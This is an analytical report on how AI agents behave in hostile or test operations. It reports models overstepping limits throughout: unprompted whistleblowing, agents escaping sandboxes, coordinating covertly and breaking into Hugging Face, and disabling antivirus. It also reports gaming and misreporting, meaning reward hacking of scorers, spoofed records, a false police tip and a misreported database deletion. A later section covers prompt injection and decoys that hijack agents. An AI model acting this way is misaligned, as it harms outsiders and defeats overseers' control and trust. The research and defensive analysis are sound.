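In Anthropic's May 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes went to the authorities. In one simulation, it was managing information for a drug company when it found plans to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. A simulated user had asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could step in, Claude emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. In other runs, it locked users out of systems.

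This required flagrant wrongdoing, access to tools such as email or a command line, and standing instructions that encouraged initiative. In the drug company test, the model's instructions were to act boldly in service of values such as integrity and public welfare, and to follow its conscience. Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat less extreme actions. Anthropic said at the time that the behaviour had appeared only in tests with unusually broad tool access and instructions of this kind.

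Anthropic also searched 414 audit transcripts per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These counts include actions other than reporting wrongdoing, and the scenarios were designed to provoke trouble, so the 14% rate is weak evidence of how often Opus 4 would report wrongdoing in everyday use.

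Other developers' models have also reported wrongdoing in tests. The programmer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test in which a model with email access finds evidence of corporate wrongdoing. According to Simon Willison's weblog, models told to act boldly contacted the government in an average of 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok 3 Mini contacted the government in every run, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter.

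Later, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported that Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of such runs and the media in 90%. The type of access also made a large difference for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contacted the government in 80% of runs when it had an email tool, but never when it had a command line instead. Neowin calls the test playful, and results from a single fictional company are limited evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

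In October 2025, Anthropic ran *Petri*, a tool in which AI agents audit other models, on 14 leading models and again elicited whistleblowing. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that such reporting is generally inappropriate for current systems, because of privacy and the substantial risk of leaks from "confused attempts at whistleblowing".

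An agent taking part in a crime would often have both the evidence and the tools to report it. But few criminals would tell their agent to follow its conscience. The Russian-speaking fraudster saved instructions telling the model to work without ethical refusals. An agent that sees only a small technical piece of the job, as GTG-1002's sub-agents did, may not recognise any wrongdoing to report. Talos describes models that objected, refused or demanded proof of permission, but none that contacted the police.

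The recipient also has to believe the report. Police might ignore an unsigned email from an AI system, and false alarms will make this more likely. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

### Open-weight models and unseen operators

If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the provider can't see what the agent does, so investigators can't trace the operator through the provider's logs. Prompt logs and instruction files still remain, and Talos recovered the agent's reports and diary even though the Spanish-speaking operator switched to a model without safety training. A locally run agent can also leak secrets in an email as easily as a hosted one.

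An agent might report its operator. In SnitchBench, the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B contacted the government in about 45% of runs. Someone who can modify a model could probably train this tendency out of it, although SnitchBench didn't test modified versions.

Some operators use hosted models only to build a system that then runs without them. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform. Anthropic knew about the platform only because the consultant believed, rightly or not, that designing it required a more capable model than the local ones.

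How long that need lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that they trail by a few months. For many adversaries, the practical gap may be smaller. In the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its stronger Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. An open-weight model could therefore replace the models these operators used without matching the best available system.

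This evidence, like the record of what adversaries have delegated, covers only operators who were exposed. Anthropic's reports have further biases. The company says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so they probably make the average operator look more ambitious than they are. Guru and colleagues' sample of 832 accounts includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which favours operators who used Claude heavily. Nobody can calculate an operator's chance of exposure from these cases because the total number of operators is unknown.

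## When do agents take actions nobody authorised?

Adversaries don't publish reports about agents that exceeded their orders, so the best evidence comes from operators who had no hostile aim. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all described agents that attacked or deceived outsiders during tests. Almost all of these agents seem to have been trying to complete the tasks they were given.

### Overreach or a different aim

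Suppose the theft crew's agent breaks into the network of the firm's accountant without being told to. If it is looking for a copy of the client list, this is overreach, because it is still pursuing the task but by means the crew didn't authorise. If it is looking for a place to run where the crew can't shut it down, it is pursuing a different aim.

The crew could probably make overreach less common by choosing a job the agent can finish by permitted means, or by stating what is off limits. Neither step would do much about an agent with a different aim, because getting the client list wouldn't achieve that aim.

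Evidence that agents pursue aims different from their users' comes mainly from artificial scenarios. Anthropic has described models that disobeyed a user's instructions for reasons of their own, for example to protect another model or steer a human coworker. The incidents of 2026 mostly look like overreach, as did a case from July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway, then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. Nothing suggested that it had any purpose beyond working on the app.

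### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym uses 898 tasks to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran it on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they instead left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they suspected it held material that would help them with the test.

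The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models on other tasks.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent, stuck on an impossible task, tried to get around its internet block. Others began leaving notes on an internal server. | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. | A team saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet access. |
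| 26–27 June | Agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. | An alert led responders to the test. On-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity brought the server down. | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests. |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, started a new message board and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that they had found online. | |
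| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | |
| 17 July | | After Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | Agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems. | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect the two incidents and disclose them. |

At Hugging Face, the agents went from a first foothold on one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs.

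OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together. The first note on the server, from 12 May, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By July they were using the board to share tools and stolen credentials, address messages to one another and settle conflicts between their actions. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In September the company confirmed another case. Agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

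Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. At least one agent refused to join in because it judged another agent's activity malicious.

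OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks, but the investigators give a slightly different motive. According to Greenblatt, the agents had within four hours worked out how to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results. noze also says the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

Either way, this was overreach, because the agents were trying to get credit for the tasks OpenAI had set them. It was reward hacking as well, because they were no longer trying to do what those tasks were meant to measure. They also helped other agents with separate tasks, though nobody had asked them to.

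Some agents tried to erase or falsify the records of their work. OpenAI found that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and saw little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. It says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors rely on. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained spoofed material. An operator who reads only what an agent displays could therefore be misled, even if an accurate log exists elsewhere.

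The investigation was unpaid, but it was short, and OpenAI could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

### Why the warnings didn't help

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, well before the break-in at Hugging Face. In June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board. In July, they found that agents had taken over the server, and treated this mainly as a flaw to repair. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or why it mattered.

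OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and did so within hours of the alert on 19 July. It therefore lost control only temporarily, but for weeks its staff didn't realise they needed to intervene. OpenAI says the monitors it has since installed, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

An adversary could easily make the same mistake. Hacking normally produces unusual network traffic, so the operator of a hacking agent may have trouble telling its assigned work from its unauthorised work.

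### Obstacles as a trigger

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to work for longer. Both findings fit overreach better than a different aim, because agents with a different aim would have had just as much reason to break out when their tasks were easy.

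OpenAI's training had also rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which earned it a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

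Agents can behave similarly even when their task involves no hacking. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave ordinary office work to agents based on commercially available models.

In an experiment by Irregular, a user asked for the date on which the chief executive would step down, which appeared only in a restricted document. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which found that it wasn't allowed to open the document and gave up. But Irregular had instructed the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its sub-agents work creatively around obstacles. The lead agent falsely claimed that the board of directors was furious and ordered the analyst to use every exploit it could. The analyst then found a weakness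 in the document system, gave itself administrator access and delivered the date.

In another experiment, an agent on a backup server was asked to download a file that was actually malware, and the server's antivirus software blocked it. The agent was likely to stop there, but in at least one run it disabled the protection and finished the download, because its instructions described downloads as urgent and told it not to accept errors. Other agents in the study smuggled company secrets past software meant to prevent leaks.

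Irregular names four factors that contributed to this behaviour:

- **Autonomy for generic action.** The agent can run any code or command, instead of choosing from a few narrow tools.
- **Sense of agency.** Its instructions encourage initiative or stress that the task is urgent.
- **Environmental cues and obstacles.** Messages such as "access denied", or a mention of known security flaws, draw its attention to ways around a barrier.
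- **Multi-agent feedback loops.** Two agents that are both stuck keep pushing each other to try something more drastic.

These experiments show overreach too. The users got what they had asked for, and the agents seem to have had no other purpose. The study can't show how often office agents turn to hacking, because Irregular selected examples from its runs and doesn't give overall rates. It also can't show how much each of the four factors contributes, because Irregular didn't vary them one at a time.

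### A shared name and a false tip

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, the model found the real company online and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

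Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse. It published a malicious software package on a public site, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated. But when Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitoring model that read this reasoning also treated the environment as simulated and missed the incident.

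Anthropic found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the assigned exercises, so these were again cases of overreach. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) went further and said the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is fairly convincing for Opus 4.7, which was told to attack a company of that name and given no limits. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which kept going as signs mounted that it was harming outsiders.

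Agents can take unauthorised actions at a substantial rate when they have internet access and a hacking task. In AISI tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Fortune reports that the agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. KRDO reports that agents also used deception to pressure a human approver. AISI called it the most severe unprompted deception of a real person it had seen, but found no evidence of real-world harm.

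Most incidents are less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

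Anthropic attributes most of this to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes this definition in its report on the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip doesn't fit the definition well, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder.

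Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. This too was overreach, because the model was still doing its assigned task, and a gap in the instructions was enough to allow it.

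The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

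### Would a hostile operator's agents do the same?

Irregular's four factors are all common in hostile operations. The French-speaking credential thief, for example, gave an agent broad permissions and told it to exhaust all possibilities. Security controls constantly block agents that attack companies. Many adversaries also use several agents at once, and Cairn's agents share a board by design.

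Hostile agents also spend a lot of time on tasks they can't complete. The Cairn campaign got into only about one in twelve of the sites it attacked. If impossible tasks push agents towards drastic measures, criminals' agents may face that pressure more often than the agents in OpenAI's test did.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four hacking incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That offers little reassurance about agents whose operators do order cyberattacks. Adversaries also look for models that won't refuse, and in doing so may avoid the safeguards that keep agents within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions of its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside an ExploitGym task to less than 1% of the original level.

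Adversaries can get part of that protection too, by instructing their agents to stay within certain limits. But an adversary who wants an agent to break into one network and leave another alone is asking it to make a finer distinction than a company that wants no break-ins at all. Few of the operators whose logs Talos recovered seem to have written instructions that careful. Many probably also review less than OpenAI did, with its monitoring software and staff on call.

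However, a criminal would have ordered much of what alarmed OpenAI. A criminal who wanted an agent to break into companies and steal passwords would consider the Hugging Face intrusion a success, apart from the choice of victim. The Cairn operator accepted almost any online shop of a certain kind as a target, so the agents had few ways to exceed their orders.

The tests also differ from real attacks. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score and had reason to infer that Hugging Face could help them get it. A thief's agent usually has no answer key to steal, although it could still tamper with any program that checks its results. The research model behind most of the intrusion was unusually persistent, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Newer models may overreach less. Anthropic found that, in a replica of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly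 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic isn't sure how well these simulations predict behaviour in the real world.

Agents working for adversaries probably use methods their operator didn't specify at least as often as agents in company tests do. Those actions would bother the operator less often than they would bother a company. Nobody has measured either rate, and the public logs of hostile operations are too few and too unrepresentative to estimate them well.

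### When overreach hurts the adversary

An agent has more ways to overstep a narrow order than a broad one. If the theft crew's agent behaved like Opus 4.7, it might attack a different firm with the same name, copy its data and delete some of its records. The crew would have committed a second crime and gained nothing from it. The mistake would be worse if the other firm were in a country whose government tolerates the crew.

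Agents that overreach also attract attention. OpenAI's agents kept some of the data and credentials they took from Hugging Face in public repositories, and Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation. That helped the two companies establish that they were looking at the same incident. This was useful to OpenAI but would be disastrous for a spy service. A criminal who planned to sell access to a victim would also lose money, because buyers won't pay for credentials that the agents have left in public.

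An agent can attract attention without attacking anyone. If the crew's agent filled in a police form as casually as Haiku 4.5 did, investigators could receive a message sent from the crew's own server. The crew might never find out, since the stolen data would show no sign of it.

Some of the damage would be to the adversary's own systems. OpenAI's agents brought down a server that other work depended on. Later they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and may have opened part of its internal network to the internet. OpenAI had to rebuild whole groups of machines, with help from outside security experts. A criminal group couldn't easily hire such experts, and it might run its agents on the same server as its stolen data and other operations. A state service has more staff to repair the damage,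 but its agents could also reach more secrets.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run had a 21% chance of including an unsanctioned action, as in AISI's tests, and the runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. The chance of an action that hurts the operator would be lower, because AISI counted every action outside the scope of its test, including some that a criminal would welcome.

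## Can someone else take over an adversary's agent?

An outsider can sometimes redirect an AI agent by placing text where the agent will read it. When a hostile agent breaks into a computer, the computer's owner is well placed to do this, because the agent has to read what it finds there. Outsiders can also tamper with the models and tools an operator relies on, or with the messages the operator's agents send one another.

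### Prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's orders and everything it reads during a task as one stream of text. The model has to infer which parts are orders, and prompt injection works because the model can mistake an outsider's text for an order. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection can be, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

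*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a web page, document or database that the agent reads. Indirect injection is the main risk for hostile operators, but a scam chatbot is open to both kinds because strangers can type to it.

Suppose the theft crew's agent is searching the firm's network for the client list. Every file, error message and login page it reads comes from a machine the firm controls. The firm's security staff could plant a document containing instructions to stop, or to search a worthless server instead. A company can reduce this risk by letting its own agent read only trusted sources, but the crew can't, because its agent has to read the firm's files to find the list.

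Criminals used the technique in the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, hijacking their targets' agents to help steal data (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). But the evidence on hijacking hostile agents comes mainly from laboratory tests.

### Counting agents with decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted one to detect AI attackers for the research organisation Palisade. It imitates a badly protected server, and its messages contain instructions for any language model that reads them to do something harmless but unusual. Ordinary attack software ignores these instructions. A person could follow them, but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers count a visitor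 that follows the instructions as a potential agent, and one that also replies quickly as a confirmed agent.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 14 potential and three confirmed agents in December 2025, after 16.6 million attempts. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the attempts had passed 21 million, but the numbers of potential and confirmed agents hadn't changed.

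These counts predate the campaigns of autumn 2026. They also come from decoys that mostly attract indiscriminate scanning, whereas the Cairn operator gave agents lists of chosen shops. An agent that ignores the planted request looks like ordinary software, so the count could fall as models get better at resisting injection, even if attacks by agents increase.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, avoid this problem by making the agent write something to get what it is looking for. For example, their decoy requires a written record of a software change before it releases credentials. They then compare the wording with samples from known models. Together with any model name the agent gave, this comparison identified the right model among 15 in about 90% of cases. When they told six models to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. Investigators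 could use the result to decide which provider to ask for logs, though it doesn't reveal the operator.

### From planted orders to planted evidence

Early defences gave the attacking agent new instructions. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, which runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent exploits one, the reply includes instructions hidden from human viewers. These either keep the agent busy with pointless steps or lead it to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky similarly protected all 11 of their practice machines with traps, fake credentials and ways of hiding real assets.

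Fixed traps of this kind did not stop newer models in *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 13 traps around 15 vulnerable web applications and gave each of four models three attempts at every application. The models broke into as many applications as they did without the traps. They ignored planted instructions that didn't fit what they were looking for, and dropped leads such as fake accounts after one or two checks.

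The researchers' own system, AgentSnare, generates a decoy computer as the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that suits the agent's apparent aim. Another program records each invented fact so that later answers agree with it. The agents tried to submit proof of success 724 times, and in 648 of those attempts the proof came from the decoy. An operator would have trouble catching these false reports, because the agent's log would support them.

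*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets an attack continue against a copy of the target site. AI agents read a web application's code in advance and plan decoy pages and credentials. When a visitor uses one of these, a router sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site. The test attackers included ARTEX, an open-source program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. In about half of the runs with decoys, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real site stayed intact. On 30 of 120 tasks, it reported a planted secret as genuine. In five of those 30 reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy.

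Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, used a fake page that claimed to need an API key to try to trick agents into revealing their own. Agents did so in nine of 48 runs, all involving the same two of the eight agent programs tested, running on DeepSeek models. These two programs gave up the key in all six runs with the smaller DeepSeek model and in three of six with the larger one. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 recognised the trick and refused. Another program, Strix, was safe because its attack tools couldn't reach the key.

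A different approach uses the model's safety training against the attacker. The security company Tracebit hid short passages on sensitive subjects in decoy secrets, so that an agent that opened a decoy would refuse to continue. Help Net Security reports that across five models, the share of runs that achieved at least one attack goal fell from 91% to 15%.

| Defence | Attacker | Successful attacks without the defence | Successful attacks with it |
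|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traps | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | The same four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Duplicate site | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Duplicate site | ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| AgentTrap | Eight programs with Claude or DeepSeek models | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Tracebit's passages | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% (full administrator access) | 0% |

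Newer models therefore seem to resist planted orders better than the models of 2024 did, although no study in the table tested old and new models side by side. They are much worse at resisting planted evidence than planted orders, because an agent can't attack a system without relying on most of the information it gets from that system.

Warning the agent only partly helps. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which Rouxii, an attack program designed to look for deception, identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. But Rouxii broke into none of the 15 applications when AgentSnare protected them, compared with three when they had no defence.

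Tracebit's method doesn't require the agent to obey or believe anything, which may explain why a fixed text still stops recent models. Its weakness is that it depends on the model's safety training. Criminals already use models with that training removed, and Tracebit hasn't tested its method on those.

### Tampering with the operator's tools

An agent also depends on its model and the program that runs it, and often on add-ons and stored notes. Someone who tampers with any of these can influence the agent before it reaches a target. A doctored add-on could copy everything the agent reads, and a doctored model could behave normally until a particular phrase appears. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society* that false entries in an agent's memory can lie dormant and so get past checks that cover one exchange at a time.

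Adversaries are probably more exposed than companies to having their agents taken over. Many run free attack programs written by strangers, or models that strangers have altered to remove refusals, and they can't easily ask a reputable supplier to vouch for either. Police have exploited similar dependence before. Until 2021, the FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone service that criminals used.

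Using free or stolen access to a model can also let someone else take over an agent. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that imitated a model provider's service. Someone found it and added it to a network offering "free" models, and a real coding agent then connected to it. The honeypot received the agent's session history, a list of the agent's tools and details of the user's files. It didn't send back any commands, but a malicious host could have. That user may have been innocent, but a criminal looking for free or stolen model access runs the same risk. A hostile host could read the criminal's whole plan and redirect the agent.

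### Misleading messages between agents

When an operator uses several agents, messages from one agent can compromise another. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which 94.4% of the agents tested were vulnerable to prompt injection, and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less vulnerable. But an agent can't simply ignore messages from other agents, because they are usually a legitimate part of the job.

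One deception could spread to other agents through Cairn's shared board. If an agent read a planted file and posted its contents as fact, the others would plan around it without seeing its source. An outsider who gained access to the board could post false information directly. OpenAI's agents, which coordinated through a message board nobody had approved, similarly acted on notes from agents they had no way to vet.

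The theft crew's coordinating agent has the same weakness. If the firm deceives one sub-agent with a fake client list, the coordinator may call off the rest of the search, ending the whole operation.

### Failures without a hijacker

Groups of agents can also go wrong without anyone interfering with them. In the best-known precedent, which involved much simpler programs, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. At one point the Dow Jones index was down by nearly 1,000 points. US market regulators reported that September that an investment firm's program had begun selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, setting its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. A five-second pause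 on the futures exchange helped to halt the fall.

Nobody had hijacked these programs, and each did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. Manipulation may still have played a part. A London trader who had been placing fake orders in the same market later pleaded guilty to fraud, though how much those orders contributed is disputed. Zhang and colleagues list cascading failures like this among the risks that fixing individual agents can't remove.

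Hostile agents could get stuck in similar loops. If two gangs' agents met in one network, each with a script like exploit_agent's for removing rivals' access tools, they might keep deleting each other's tools and reinstalling their own until the activity alerted the victim. Neither gang would find an intruder's instructions in its logs. An operator has to check the source of the text its agent acts on to guard against hijacking. Dealing with a loop requires a limit on how fast the agent acts, or a pause like the one in 2010, but each gang can pause only its own agent.

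### Limits on what defenders can do

An agent that has been taken over may still be dangerous. If it gives up on one firm, it may attack the next. An agent in a decoy may also be unable to finish its task, and in OpenAI's tests, the agents that discussed ways around the restrictions were mostly those with unsolved tasks. Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on closed networks, so their experiment couldn't show whether diverted agents cause trouble elsewhere.

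Striking back is riskier still. Attackers often work from other people's machines, so a counterattack may damage the computer of an earlier victim. A captured API key may also be stolen. A private company that breaks into an attacker's machine may be committing a crime, even if the attacker's own agent gave it access. The team behind Mantis tested its counterattacks only in controlled experiments, for legal and ethical reasons, and *Say Shibboleth* describes such methods as not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back. A state agency may have the authority that a company lacks, but it would have to be sure whose agent it was taking over. The stakes would be much higher with a HACCA, which someone might turn against its owner.

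Decoys can also backfire. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers can use a poorly isolated honeypot as a route into real systems, or feed it false information. In one case, attackers sent research honeypots the web addresses of legitimate security companies, and other defenders then blocked those addresses. A firm's own AI tools might also read the planted text and stop working when the firm needs them.

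It's also unclear how much decoys add to ordinary security. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system that uses decoys with one that has the same repairs but no deception. Decoys may at least be cheap. *Honeyval* (2026) found that honeypots run by language models usually cost less to operate than the agents attacking them, and kept most agents occupied for longer than simpler decoys did.

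Finally, a decoy affects only an agent that encounters it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that honeypots can't reach AI that an attacker uses entirely offline, such as to write malware. Even with Roh and colleagues' router, an attack can succeed if it reaches the real site before the visitor touches anything fake. If the theft crew's agent opens the sales database first and finds the client list, the firm's decoys will make no difference.

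## What can an agent be trusted with in a given operation?

An agent that fails one time in ten would be excellent for some hostile jobs and ruinous for others, so an operator deciding how far to trust it has to examine the job as closely as the agent.

### Six questions about the job

Six questions cover most of the context. The theft crew, which wants one firm's client list, would answer them roughly like this:

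1. Can the operator check the result? Only partly. The crew can ring a few of the numbers to see whether they work, but that won't reveal whether half the list is missing.
2. Can the operator undo an error? If the agent copies the wrong file, it can go back for the right one. Nobody can undo an alarm.
3. How many tries does the operator get? Probably one or two, since a failed break-in may lead the firm to tighten its security.
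4. Must the work stay unnoticed? For months if the crew plans to sell the list quietly, but only until the agent has finished copying if it plans to extort the firm.
5. How long is the job? Say it takes 100 steps.
6. Does success depend on political or human judgement? Hardly, because a client list is a fairly definite thing. "Anything that would embarrass the firm" would be a much harder order, even on the same network.

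The answers affect one another. A long job is far easier to delegate if the operator can check and repeat each part, and a low success rate hardly matters to an operator with a thousand targets.

### A hundred steps, a thousand tries

Suppose each step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then the per-step probability raised to the number of steps. An agent that is 98% reliable per step completes the crew's 100 steps with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. At 99.5% per step, the figure is 61%, though someone who watched both agents take only a few steps would struggle to tell them apart. If a person did 50 of the steps without a mistake, the 98% agent would complete the other 50 about 36% of the time.

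Attacking many targets can make up for a low success rate. An agent that gets into only 5% of its targets is a poor choice for the crew, which has one target. But a criminal who sends the same agent after 1,000 shops can expect it to get into about 50. If the attempts are independent, the total will fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time.

The average is 50 whether or not the attempts are independent, but the range is narrow only if they are. If every attempt relies on the same software flaw or the same account with a provider, one patch or one ban can stop them all. In the extreme case, all 1,000 attempts succeed or fail together, and the criminal has a 95% chance of getting nothing.

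### When delegation pays

Let V be what success is worth to the operator, L what failure costs, and p the chance of success. On average the operator gains pV and loses (1 − p)L, so delegation pays only if

p > L / (L + V).

Suppose the client list is worth 10 units to the crew, and a failed theft costs 90 because the investigation would end its other business. To be profitable on average, the agent must succeed more than 90% of the time, which over 100 steps requires about 99.9% reliability per step. Even the agent with 99.5% reliability per step would lose the crew about 29 units per attempt on average. For a mass thief, a success might also be worth 10 units, but a failure might cost only 0.1, mostly for computing. The agent then needs to succeed only about 1% of the time, so the one that fails at 95% of its targets is profitable.

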